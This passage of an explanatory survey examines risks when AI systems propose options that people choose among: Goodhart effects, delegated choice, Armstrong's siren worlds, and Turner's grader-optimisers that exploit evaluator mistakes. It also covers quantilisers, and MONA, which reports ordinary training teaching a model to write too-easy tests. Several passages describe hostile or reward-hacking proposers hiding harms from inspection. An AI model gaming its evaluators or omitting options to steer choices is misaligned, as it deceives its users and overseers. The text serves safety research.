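For example, suppose half of all plans are good, with true value 1, and half are bad, with true value −1. Suppose also that the selector overestimates a plan's value by at least *x* with probability 1/*x*², for any *x* of 1 or more, and accepts only plans it judges to be worth at least 10. It accepts a good plan if it overestimates the value by at least 9, which has probability 1/81, and a bad plan if it overestimates the value by at least 11, which has probability 1/121. The selector therefore accepts good plans about 1.5 times as often as bad ones, so only about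 60% of the plans it accepts are good.

| Minimum judged value | Plans that pass | Good plans among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 90% |
| 3 | 16% | 80% |
| 10 | 1% | 60% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 51% |

A mild filter works well, but an extremely strict one is hardly better than a coin toss, because plans pass it almost entirely through errors in judging them. If the errors were standard normal instead, 99.9% of the plans judged at 3 or more would be good, and a stricter filter would do even better.

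In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved general versions of both results. Suppose error is independent of true value. If error has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the expected true value of accepted options falls back to that of an option drawn at random as the minimum judged value rises. If error is instead light-tailed (in a slightly strengthened sense) and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit. They note that this model could describe a satisficer who picks at random among acceptable options, so satisficing gives little protection if the standard is extreme. The same is true of a quantiliser, which picks at random from a top fraction of options, if that fraction is tiny.

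Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising a model for diverging from its original behaviour, but Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an extremely high score. Its average score could then be arbitrarily high while its divergence stayed close to zero and its true value hardly changed. They do not claim that training would usually find this strategy, since that depends on how the model is trained.

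How often errors are heavy-tailed has to be measured. When Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a small language model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, the scores looked roughly normal. Scores for random token strings were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but the researchers tested only two fairly small reward models and warn that future ones may differ. They also think their assumption that the error is independent of the goal probably fails in practice. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption and found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. They also give an example in which over-optimisation occurs with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error.

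Optimising for a flawed measure can also produce results worse than the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) adds a benign case, in which true value has the heavier tail and optimisation stays useful. This case could apply to the inventors in Girotra and colleagues' study, if a few ideas are far better than the rest. It is less likely to apply to hotel bookings, where most rooms are of similar quality and a listing can be very misleading.

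### A few good looks against many poor ones

An AI system can judge far more options than a person can, but perhaps less accurately. Liang (2025) models this trade-off in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*. Her main case is a dating platform where AI imitations of users meet in their place, but she says the model also fits a family buying a home. The family can visit a few homes, or it can describe its ideal home to an AI system that searches thousands.

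Each home in the model has *k* attributes, which give it a position in *k*-dimensional space. The family's ideal is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, the available homes are scattered uniformly through the ball, and the family wants the one closest to the centre. The family can tell exactly which of the homes it visits is closest. The AI system has noisy estimates of both the home and the ideal, with a normal error of standard deviation σ in every attribute.

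With a single attribute, the best of *m* visited homes is on average 1/(*m* + 1) from the ideal. If σ is 0.05, an AI search over unlimited homes ends up about 0.056 away, because error usually makes the home that seems perfect look better than it is. Seventeen visits do slightly better. Liang proves that for any number of attributes and any level of error, some finite number of visits beats an unlimited AI search, and that two visits are enough when there are sufficiently many attributes. In her simulation, with σ² at 0.05 and 10,000 candidates, the AI search does better than two visits when there are few attributes, but worse from about 150 attributes upwards.

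But the family gains very little from those two visits. By Liang's formulas, with 150 attributes, the average distance from the ideal is 0.993 for a random home and 0.990 for the better of two. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so nearly every home is about equally unsuitable and neither method does much better than chance.

The result also depends on how error grows with complexity. As the number of attributes rises, the homes must differ less on each one to stay inside the ball. At 150 attributes, the standard deviation between homes is about 0.08 per attribute, but the system's error is still 0.22 for the home and 0.22 for the ideal. A system whose errors shrank along with the differences between homes could keep its advantage, given enough candidates. Liang shows that, for a fixed number of attributes, an unlimited search approaches a perfect match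 as the error goes to zero. She adds that the two-visit result matters only if people care about many attributes that cannot be predicted from a few others. The result also assumes that people judge accurately in person, but a family can easily miss damp in the walls.

The system might instead suggest homes for the family to visit, which is closer to how menus work. Liang conjectures that when homes have very many attributes, the system's best *m* suggestions would be little better than *m* random homes, so the family would do better to visit one extra home than to use the system. In an extension, she divides candidates into two groups that are equally suitable but differ in how much data the system has on them. In a large pool, the system picks someone from the data-rich group more than half the time, and the probability approaches 1 as the number of attributes grows. Similarly, a hotel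 with a detailed listing might displace an equally good one with a sparse listing, without anyone intending it.

### Setting the rules before the proposer searches

Economists have long studied proposers who, unlike those discussed so far, have a stake in which option is chosen. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010), a *principal* lets an *agent* with different preferences choose a project. The principal decides in advance which kinds of project to permit. She can verify the chosen project's characteristics, but she does not know what else was available.

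*A Model of Probabilistic Rules for Project Acceptance*, a note inspired by their work, gives figures that fit a travel assistant working on commission. Hotel A is always available and is worth 10 to the traveller and 9 to the assistant. Hotel B is worth 100 to the traveller and 7 to the assistant, but has rooms only 70% of the time. The assistant can leave a hotel out but cannot lie about one. If the traveller is willing to accept either hotel, the assistant always proposes A and she gets 10. If she announces beforehand that she will accept only B, the assistant proposes B whenever it is available, and she gets 70 on average.

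The drawback of this rule is that she stays at home when B is full. She would like to accept A only in those cases, but she cannot tell when they occur. She can do slightly better by promising to always accept B and to accept A with a probability of just under 7/9. The assistant then still prefers to propose B when it can, and her average rises to about 72.

The traveller's average of 70 depends on her keeping to her rule. Once the assistant has proposed A, she gets 10 if she accepts and nothing if she refuses. If the assistant predicts that she will give in, it will propose A every time, and her average will fall to 10. A rule written into software might be easier to keep than a resolution, provided she cannot override it when she is tired of looking.

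Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, ask how much a principal loses by delegating a search. The agent draws *n* options independently from the same distribution, sees what each is worth to both parties, and proposes one. The principal accepts it only if its value to her passes a threshold she announced beforehand. They prove that, however far the agent's interests diverge from hers, a suitable threshold secures at least half of what she would get on average by seeing all *n* options and taking her favourite.

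Suppose ten hotels each have a value to the traveller that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of the ten is worth 91 on average, and the worst, which an assistant with exactly opposite interests would propose, is worth 9 on average. Kleinberg and Kleinberg set the threshold at the median value of the best option, here about 93. Half the time at least one hotel meets the threshold, and the assistant must then propose one worth at least 93, so the traveller gets at least 47 on average. The general proof must also account for how far options exceed the threshold. For any particular hotel, there is at least an even chance that no other hotel meets the threshold, in which case the assistant must propose that hotel if it meets the threshold.

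The guarantee improves to about 63% if the two parties' values are independent and no exact value has positive probability. If the principal can also see what a proposal is worth to the agent, she can demand more from options that suit the agent especially well, which raises the guarantee to nearly 75% for large searches.

In this model, the principal gains nothing by asking for a longer menu. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can do as well by hearing one proposal and accepting or rejecting it as she can with any more complicated procedure. For example, a proposer that can foresee how the traveller will pick from three hotels can offer the one it prefers alongside two that the traveller will pass over.

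The conditions are demanding. The traveller must know the distribution of values and how many options the assistant considers. If it looks at two hotels instead of ten, the chance that either passes 93 is only 13%. She must also accept staying at home half the time. Most importantly, she must observe a proposal's value correctly. If she sees only its judged value, a self-interested assistant can pass the threshold with a hotel that merely looks excellent. AI safety researchers call extreme cases of this siren worlds.

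*Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) describes later work that relaxes some of these conditions. When the principal cannot check a proposal's value and can only rule options in or out beforehand, no rule guarantees her a fixed share of what she would get with full information. The same is true when checking is possible but costly. Competition helps because each agent wants the principal to choose its own proposal. With enough agents who have similar sets of options, she can get close to the full-information result. She can also learn the distribution by dealing with the same agent repeatedly.

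A person can also write the menu and let the AI system choose from it. *Polynomial-Time Approximation Schemes via Utility Alignment* (Bowers, Garbea and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the agent (here, the AI system) values each option as the principal (the person) does, plus a fixed bias that she knows. If she writes the best possible menu and the agent must choose something from it, the 10% of cases that are worst for the agent contribute at most 20% of her expected value. With such a menu, the two therefore do well in largely the same cases, even though their preferences differ.

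Giving up the choice requires more trust. Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that someone willing to let an agent decide every possible problem must expect to agree with its preferences once she learns its beliefs and values. For a particular kind of decision, she can tolerate much more disagreement if the agent is better informed or has better options. People hire financial advisers on this basis, even though they would rather not pay the fees.

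### When the proposer moves first

In all these delegation models, the person sets the terms before the agent proposes anything. In Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 agenda-setter model, the proposer has that advantage instead. A school board, for example, proposes a budget, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the budget reverts to a fixed fallback.

Suppose the deciding voter's ideal budget is 100, the fallback if the vote fails is 60, and she dislikes overspending and underspending equally. She will accept anything from 60 to 140. A board that wants to spend as much as possible therefore proposes 140, which leaves her no better off than if the vote had failed. The worse the fallback is for her, the larger the budget the board can get. With a fallback of 90 it could get only 110, but with a fallback of 0 it could get 200.

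Offering the voter several budgets may not change the outcome much. If the board offers her 136, 138 and 140, she picks 136, which is still 36 more than she wanted. One rival proposal of 105 would help her far more than a hundred further budgets from the board.

The model assumes that the board knows the voter's preferences and the fallback, that nobody can amend the proposal, and that the board will spend what it promised. It also assumes that the voter cannot commit herself before the board makes its proposal. If she could credibly threaten to reject anything above 100, the board would propose 100 instead of 140.

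An AI proposer can have more control than Romer and Rosenthal's board, because it may also write the explanation that accompanies each option. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) defines *selection power* as control over which options exist, which ones people see, and how they are framed. An agent with this power can steer the result by leaving out valid options that suit it less, even if it obeys every rule about what it may do. The researchers, who work at the bank Santander, propose generating candidates outside the agent and narrowing them down by rules it cannot alter. They report that in tests on financial scenarios, this stopped the agent from guaranteeing an outcome, though some options still won disproportionately often. Their design also makes taking no action a normal outcome. By Romer and Rosenthal's logic, the protection this gives depends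 on how good doing nothing would be.

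## The argument that options built to be chosen are unsafe

Announcing a threshold in advance protects a traveller only if she can judge what the proposed hotel is worth to her. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, considered an extreme case in which the people choosing cannot judge what the options are worth to them. In his thought experiment, the proposer is far more intelligent than they are and wants to harm them, but must be honest.

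### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Armstrong imagined a superintelligent AI system that is evil and has hidden this from its makers, who have confined it to answering questions. They ask it to design possible futures, each with a pathway for bringing it about. People inspect the futures, and if they approve one, its pathway produces exactly that future. Constraints make the system carry out these steps honestly, so it can do evil only by choosing which futures to show.

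Armstrong argued that futures designed to be chosen are unsafe. People examine a future using what he called their *inspection criteria*, which include their values and also how they inspect: which first impressions they follow up, which summary figures they ask for, and which schemes they use to find out what is really going on. A whole future contains far more than any inspection can cover, so an AI system can design one that passes inspection and fill the uninspected parts with suffering. Armstrong called this a *siren world*.

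More inspection might not help. In the version that Armstrong thought would fool him, the world at first looks complicated and a little frightening. As the inspector studies it, she trusts it more and more, because she seems to gain a deeper understanding of her own values and finds a satisfying answer to every doubt.

The same trick works on a small scale. Suppose a hostile assistant knows that the traveller checks price, location and guest reviews but never asks about fire exits. It can show her only hotels with blocked exits and still answer all her questions truthfully.

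The argument does not require a hostile system. If somebody could design a siren world, then that world is already among the possible futures, and a search through all of them for the one that best meets the criteria might find it. Armstrong considered the reply that good futures should outnumber siren worlds, because making people happy is probably simpler than making them miserable and also building whatever it takes to hide the misery. But he thought that if futures were ranked by how good they seem, both would rank below what he called *marketing worlds*, where everything serves to impress the inspector. A really good future would seem less impressive because its people would have better things to do than show how happy they are. A marketing world need not hide anything evil, and nobody has to intend any harm, but it may still be a terrible place to live.

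He later illustrated the point with a contest between two superintelligences that both know how an outside observer will score them. One looks after independent, happy people without forcing them to do anything. The other controls human-like puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. The second should score higher on any scale the observer can apply, because it has nothing to take care of besides its score.

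Adding more checks does not close the gap between seeming good and being good. Suppose people begin with a summary score, then run an automated audit, then take a quick look in person. A search for the best result would return futures that score well on the summary, pass the audit and appeal to the person looking. Each check does remove some bad options, which is valuable when the options were not selected to pass it. But all the checks together make up the inspection criteria, so adding one only changes what the search optimizes for. Only criteria that captured everything people value would close the gap, and Armstrong observed that anyone who had those would already have solved the problem of giving an AI system good values.

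### Searching less hard

Nobody can search all possible futures, so the practical question is how intensive a search has to be before this becomes a problem. Armstrong blamed excessive optimisation, and all his remedies involve optimising less.

One remedy is to satisfice. People would count any future they judge pretty good as acceptable, then pick an acceptable one at random. Siren and marketing worlds score highest, but they have to meet very specific requirements, so ordinary acceptable worlds vastly outnumber them.

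Another approach is to rank only a limited random sample of possible futures. A thousand random futures would almost certainly include no siren world, but they would probably include nothing good either. Armstrong guessed that finding good ones would take a sample of at least a trillion. A reader suggested going through random futures and stopping at the first acceptable one, and Armstrong agreed that this was better.

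In the discussion he supposed, for illustration, that one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world.

| Method | Chance of finding nothing acceptable | Chance of ending up with a siren or marketing world |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 10⁹⁹ random worlds | 90% | 1 in 10²¹ |
| Best of 10¹⁰¹ | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 10¹⁹ |
| Best of 10¹²² | practically none | practically certain |
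| First acceptable world | none | 1 in 10²⁰ |

On these assumptions, an enormous range of sample sizes is both large enough to be useful and small enough to be safe. But the figures are invented, and nobody knows how rare siren worlds are among real options. Stopping at the first acceptable world also works only if the order is random. A hostile proposer that controls the order will put the siren world first. In the same way, a traveller who books the first hotel that seems good enough will book whichever such hotel the proposer lists first. Picking at random among acceptable options has the same weakness if the proposer decides which options the traveller sees.

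Armstrong's last remedy is to consider only futures that people could bring about through a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a particular stock or support a particular charity, lead to 2²⁵ futures, or about 33 million. He thought a set this small was unlikely to include a marketing world. Because the decisions are important, the set is also more likely to include an acceptable future than 33 million worlds drawn at random.

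One of his examples was deciding which of 25 AI systems to switch on, on the condition that none of them optimises for the inspection criteria. Switching on one that did would bring back the search that the remedy was meant to avoid. The small number of futures is therefore only part of the protection. Thirty-three million futures are still far more than anyone could read through, and they are fairly safe because nobody built them to pass inspection.

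One commenter doubted that the strictness of a search affects the share of bad worlds it finds. If someone divides all the worlds that meet a loose standard into small pieces, the average piece has the same proportion of good worlds as the whole, so searching only one piece doesn't improve the odds unless there is some reason to prefer that piece. Armstrong answered that a single siren world in the sample displaces every acceptable one, whatever the proportion of good worlds, because only the top-ranked world is chosen. The aim is a sample that probably includes an acceptable world and probably includes no siren world.

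The commenter found the argument much clearer after this but pointed out another gap. The world that seems best is unlikely to be the best one, but it may still be no worse than an ordinary acceptable world. If seeming good and being good are unrelated among acceptable worlds, picking the one that seems best does no more harm than picking at random. Armstrong's conclusion holds only if, among the worlds that seem best, those that seem better tend to be worse.

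Another reader offered a reason why it might. The better a world already is, the harder it is to improve, whereas exploiting a human bias stays about as easy. A search for ever better impressions will therefore rely more and more on the bias, and will sacrifice real quality wherever the two compete. This is plausible for hotels, since money spent on photographs can't be spent on mattresses. But it is an assumption about the options, and whether marketing worlds are harmful or merely disappointing depends on it. The danger of siren worlds built by a hostile proposer doesn't depend on it, because the proposer includes the harm on purpose.

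### Agents that aim at a grade

In 2022 the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a related argument about an AI system's goals. They considered designs in which an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* evaluates them, and the actor's main goal is to get a high grade. Turner calls this *grader-optimisation*. When an AI system offers a menu, the grader could be the selector herself or a model of her. The actor has a reason to find any plan that raises the grade, including plans that exploit the grader's mistakes. It would therefore look for ways to fool the grader even if its developers succeeded in giving it the goal they intended.

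Turner and Baker illustrate this with a parable about a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. They assume, unrealistically, that she can change what he cares about. If she makes him care about working hard and behaving well, he becomes *value-child*. If she makes him care about doing what she would rate as working hard and behaving well, he becomes *evaluation-child*.

At first value-child and evaluation-child behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly higher ratings to plans that keep him near the gym, so he starts working a little less and spending more time there. When he becomes far more intelligent, he studies his model of her in detail and discovers that if he draws certain scribbles on a blackboard and tilts his head at a certain angle, the model gives him a rating of ten million instead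 of the usual eight or nine. Value-child could discover this too, but he would have no use for it, because scribbling doesn't help him work.

Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One reader imagined him picking up some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Turner accepted that such mistakes could happen, but thought that value-child tries to avoid them while evaluation-child searches for them.

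In *Don’t align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022), Turner applies the term "grader-optimiser" only to systems that plan in order to get a high grade. Grading a system during training does not necessarily make it a grader-optimiser. Developers might reward a robot whenever it touches a diamond, and it might come to care about diamonds, or about something else, without ever caring about the reward. Someone who thinks of a few plans and takes the one that feels best isn't a grader-optimiser either.

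By this definition, the danger comes from what produced the traveller's three plans, not from her comparing them. A program that ranks ten thousand plans by how likely she is to book them is designed to get a favourable evaluation from her. It is harder to say whether a preference-trained assistant has the same aim, because it was trained on people's evaluations but may have ended up with a different aim.

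Turner and Baker think the problem is just as bad for simple goals, such as making diamonds or moving a single strawberry. The problem comes from having to grade correctly every plan that a very capable actor might find, which is hard even when the goal is easy to describe. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against intelligences at the actor's level, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor. He gives no calculation for these personal estimates.

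One reader pointed out an exception, a grader that gives one point to a single plan that people have written out in full and nothing to any other. Such a grader would have no mistakes to exploit. Turner agreed and restricted his claim to plans that people could not have specified themselves. Those are the plans for which a selector most needs an AI system, so the exception is of little use to her.

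### The replies from Shah and Christiano

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the argument was important but that it described one case of a more general risk. In his reply to *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans*, he wrote that a capable system's plans have to be strongly selected for something, and that if this differs slightly from what people want, the outcome will be bad, whether or not there is a grader to trick. The mother also has to give value-child the right values. She might instead produce a boy who values challenges that require hard work, and who enrols in ever harder courses while his grades fall. To recommend value-child, Turner would have to show that this kind of failure is less likely or less serious than evaluation-child's.

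Turner answered that values do not have to be perfect, since someone who stops craving sweets in a few situations still likes sweets. Shah replied that he was worried about a different sort of error. A trainer might reward a plan that produced pictures of diamonds because she mistook them for real ones, and the system would then put all its intelligence into producing pictures. He also denied that a grader has to be perfect, saying it only has to be good enough that the actor cannot exploit its remaining mistakes.

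In his follow-up, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner adds that nobody has ever observed a mind that cares only about one kind of goal, and that people acquire decent values without being like that. This is good evidence that something like value-child can exist, but weaker evidence that developers can produce one by training an AI system, because children and language models learn in very different ways.

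A longer comment in the discussion argued that a grader could see much more than the finished plan. A grader who sees only a DNA sequence and an instruction to release the result into a pond can easily be fooled, but one who can also read the reasoning behind the plan may learn what the sequence is for. The comment added that developers also need this kind of oversight to train value-child, because without it they will reward him for pictures of diamonds.

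Another reply, attributed to Paul Christiano, argues that generating several plans and picking the highest-scoring one is useful, and that no safe substitute works as well. Declining to build systems that search would be enough only if search were ineffective or everybody else could be persuaded to do the same. Otherwise, researchers have to get the benefits of search without the danger. Turner said that he objected only to making the grade the purpose of planning, not to planning in general. He wrote that value-child would kill you if he had bad values, and admitted that he had no way to get the benefits of search without the risks.

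Wei Dai, a participant in the same debate, compared the selector to a charitable funder. Funders read proposals from applicants who want their money, some of whom are deliberately misleading. They still make grants, but they expect to be misled sometimes and try to make their process harder to fool. Turner agreed that this is sensible in a world that already contains such applicants, but said that nobody designing the applicants from scratch would make them care only about approval. AI developers are roughly in the position of designing the applicants, since they choose how to train the proposer. The traveller is in the funder's position because she has to deal with whatever assistant the company has built, so Turner's advice is of little use to her and she has to rely on Dai's.

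Turner had also suggested that real planners are safer because they consider so few plans. He said he usually thinks of three at most. Shah did not think that considering few plans made a planner safer by itself. Two or three plans are presumably not a random sample of all plans, so their safety depends on how they were generated.

Suppose, for illustration, that one travel plan in 10,000 is a siren, meaning that it looks better than all the ordinary plans but is a disaster. If an assistant shows the traveller three plans drawn at random, the chance that at least one is a siren is 0.03%. If it drafts 10,000 plans and shows her the three she is most likely to book, the chance is 63%, the same as the chance that the 10,000 plans include a siren.

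Shah considered several reasons a short list of plans might be safe. The system might propose only plans similar to ones people have already tried, so there is a record of how they turned out. He thought this would help for a while, but people would eventually want new kinds of plans. The system might draw from a safe subset of plans, but somebody would have to say what the subset was and why the plans would come from it. It might select plans according to good values, which leaves the question of how it got those values. Or the plans might not be strongly selected for anything, in which case the system is probably not very capable.

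### Quantilisers

In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute, which Karnofsky had criticised), gave a precise form to the idea of staying close to what people already do. She proposed *quantilisers*, which start from a *base distribution*, a source of options that people trust, such as plans written by competent human planners. A quantiliser ranks these options by judged value and draws one at random from the top fraction *q*. When *q* is 1, this is the same as drawing an ordinary option from the trusted source, and as *q* approaches zero, it becomes a search for the highest score.

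The method limits expected harm even if nobody knows what form the harm might take. An option in the top fraction is 1/*q* times as likely to be chosen as it was in the base distribution, and every other option is never chosen. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, the expected harm from the quantiliser's choice is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from an ordinary draw. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee for every such measure has a higher average judged value.

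For example, let *q* be 0.01 and let the base distribution be 10,000 travel plans written by experienced human agents. The quantiliser then draws from the 100 plans that look best. Suppose the worst case, in which any sirens among the 10,000 look better than all the other plans.

| Sirens among 10,000 plans | Chance with an ordinary draw | Chance with the quantiliser | Chance when taking the top plan |
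|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, the quantiliser reduces the chance of disaster from 100% to 1%. In the last row it gives no protection, because sirens fill the entire top fraction. The bound is useful only if the trusted source produces disasters at a rate much lower than *q*.

Best-of-*n* has a similar guarantee. Picking the best of *n* independent draws makes any given option at most *n* times as likely as it is in a single draw, so best-of-100 has the same cap as a quantiliser with a *q* of 0.01. If judged values follow a normal distribution, the quantiliser's choice averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 averages 2.51, so the quantiliser does slightly better under the same cap. The guarantee partly supports Christiano's defence of generating several plans and picking the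 best. When people have good reason to trust the source of the plans, picking the best of a few can multiply the risk only by a small number.

Repeated use weakens the protection. A 1% risk of disaster is tolerable for one weekend, but over a hundred weekends the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. The protection weakens further if the quantiliser builds a plan in stages and chooses each stage separately. With a *q* of 0.01, two stages can make a particular combination 10,000 times as likely as in the base distribution, and three stages can make it a million times as likely. A quantiliser that ranks whole plans avoids this problem, but someone has to supply those plans.

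The choice of base distribution causes more trouble. Turner and Baker asked what it should be and how anyone would set *q*. They doubted that any top fraction would be suitable if the distribution were uniform over all possible plans, because nearly all the plans that would produce many diamonds might be dangerous. Human plans are a safer base, but they limit what the method can find. With a *q* of 0.01, a quantiliser's plan is roughly as inventive as the best of a hundred plans, each drafted by a different person. That may be enough for planning a weekend in Naples, but perhaps not for finding a cure that no human team has come close to.

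Developers could use a language model as the base, since it can easily produce any number of plans. The bound would then limit the chance of disaster to some multiple of the rate at which that model produces disastrous plans. If preference training has already pushed the model towards plans whose flaws evaluators overlook, that rate is no longer small, and a hundred times it may reach 100%, in which case the bound limits nothing.

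### Approving one step at a time

Some harmful plans only work over several steps. In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Shah, proposed *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a training method to prevent a system from learning such plans.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for the rewards that come after it. Suppose a travel assistant suggests flights, then a hotel, then excursions, and is rewarded when the traveller rates the finished trip highly on the booking page. It might learn to suggest a late-night flight, because tired people accept the first hotel they see and rate everything quickly. Nobody would have approved of the flight for that reason, but training reinforces it because of its effect on the later rating.

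MONA removes that credit. Its optimisation is myopic, meaning that training rewards each suggestion only for its immediate results. On its own this would make the assistant very bad at planning, so an overseer provides the foresight. She rates each suggestion by how good she expects it to be for the whole trip, and this approval is part of the immediate reward. The assistant gains nothing from suggesting a flight that makes the traveller easier to please later, unless the overseer also thinks it is a good flight.

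In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning a reward if the program passed. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were too easy. With MONA, approval for the tests depended on their own merits, and the model did not learn to make them too easy.

The protection depends on the overseer rating the flight before she sees how the trip goes. If she bases her rating on the outcome, she brings back the incentive that the method removed. But when she rates beforehand, the assistant can learn only strategies whose value she can recognise in advance, so it may miss good ones that she doesn't understand.

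MONA also doesn't prevent deception that takes only one step. A hotel description that hides the nightclub next door can win the overseer's approval immediately, and training will reinforce it. When a proposer shows one menu and the traveller picks from it once, there are no later steps for MONA to remove from the reward.

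## Experiments on whether people pick the better option

Developers who compare AI outputs usually record only which option people chose, because finding out which was better takes time and money. The few experiments that also check whether people chose the better option have quite different results, depending largely on what people were choosing between.

### Two plans for the same question

Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, tested how people choose between plans written by language models. Their 126 participants came from university courses and online forums. The plans were for answering multi-step questions, 150 in maths and 150 in trivia. For every question, one of four language models wrote two plans that were meant to differ in strategy, detail or number of steps. Each plan listed what the user should work out at each step but never gave an answer.

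The researchers measured preference and helpfulness separately. A user first saw the question with both plans and picked the one she thought would help her answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie. The software then gave her one of the two plans at random, whatever she had picked. She worked through it one step at a time, with a calculator for maths or a web search for trivia, and had three minutes to finish. A plan counted as helpful if it led people to the right answer quickly and on their first try.

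Nobody could try both plans on the same question, because they would know the answer after the first attempt. The researchers therefore had to compare different people, some of whom were better at quizzes. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's skill and each item's difficulty together. Here an item was a question paired with one of its plans, so any difference in difficulty between a question's two items comes from the plans. In the model, a person whose skill equals an item's difficulty has an even chance of a correct first answer. At a typical setting, the chance rises to 73% if their skill is one unit higher. A similar formula covers the time taken.

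Balepur and colleagues used 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to check how often each way of choosing picked the more helpful plan. They also tested GPT-4o (an OpenAI model from 2024) as a judge, six reward models, and an AI agent that attempted the questions with each plan. They counted ties as half.

| Basis for choosing | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| What most users preferred | 52.0% | 55.7% |
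| What GPT-4o preferred | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Scores from six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Which plan helped the AI agent more | 57.3% | 62.7% |

Over all 300 pairs, users scored 53.8% at picking the more helpful plan, against 50% for random guessing, a difference that chance could easily produce. In 129 pairs most users favoured the less helpful plan, which implies that most favoured the more helpful one in about 152 and that the rest were ties.

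These percentages probably slightly understate how well users chose. Each plan had only about seven attempts, so the researchers must sometimes have labelled the wrong plan as more helpful, and such mistakes pull every row of the table towards 50%. The labels are still somewhat informative, since the agent's results matched them in 62.7% of trivia pairs.

A second test does not depend on the labels. The software ignored people's picks, so some users worked with the plan they had wanted and others with the one they had rejected. Accuracy and speed were about the same in both cases. This also rules out explaining the first result by saying that different plans suit different people and each person knows what suits them, since users would then have done better with the plan they chose.

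The main weakness is that the two plans may have been too similar in value for the choice to matter. The researchers had checked the plans by hand, and in the 100 failed attempts they examined with the least helpful plans, most errors came from carrying out a sound step badly. They report a clear gap in results between the better and worse plan of each pair, but they used those same results to decide which plan was better, so luck alone would have produced a gap. Only seven users failed the study's attention checks, which included comparisons in which one plan was plainly wrong. People could apparently reject a bad plan, even though they could not tell which of two reasonable plans would serve them better.

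It is easier to explain which plans users liked than which plans helped them. Users preferred shorter plans, and in trivia they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Short plans helped somewhat in trivia, but none of the measured features predicted which maths plans would help.

Some of the faults would have been very hard to see in advance. One question asked about the country where the Auckland Aces' sport originated. Users preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but when one of them tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page. The rejected plan used two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the answer right. In a maths question about basketball, most users chose a plan that added up a player's points for the season before dividing by the number of games. Only 30% of those who followed it were right at the first try, compared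 with everyone who followed the less familiar plan of working out one game at a time.

### Research ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts judging work in their own field might do better than these users, who were new to the quiz questions. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing to write one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. An AI agent produced about 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and ranked them with a language model that compared them in pairs. Si also picked a third set by hand from the agent's output. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style to hide their origin, and 79 expert reviewers wrote 298 reviews.

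| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, ranked by AI | AI ideas, picked by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Only the differences in novelty were significant in every statistical test the researchers tried. Si's picks scored higher overall than the ranker's, and only 17 of his 49 were also among the ranker's. This suggests his taste was closer to the reviewers' than the ranker's was, but it does not show that his picks would have worked better, since nobody had yet tried any of them.

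The reviewers also agreed little with one another. The researchers split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to find the best and worst quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. Agreement was 56.1%, compared with 50% by chance. The same test on papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference gave 71.9%, so experts agree more about papers that report results than about ideas. A reviewer's overall score correlated strongly with how exciting she found the idea (0.85) and hardly at all with how feasible she thought it was (0.10).

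The comparison between the AI agent and human researchers is also limited because the researchers did not submit their best ideas. Of the 49 researchers who wrote ideas, 37 thought of theirs on the spot, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their past ideas.

In the follow-up described earlier, Si and colleagues had other experts carry out ideas from this collection, and the AI ideas' scores fell much further than the human ideas' scores. For someone choosing among ideas, it matters even more whether the ideas that scored well beforehand were the ones that turned out well. A correlation of 1 between the earlier and later scores would mean that they rose exactly in step, and 0 would mean no such relation.

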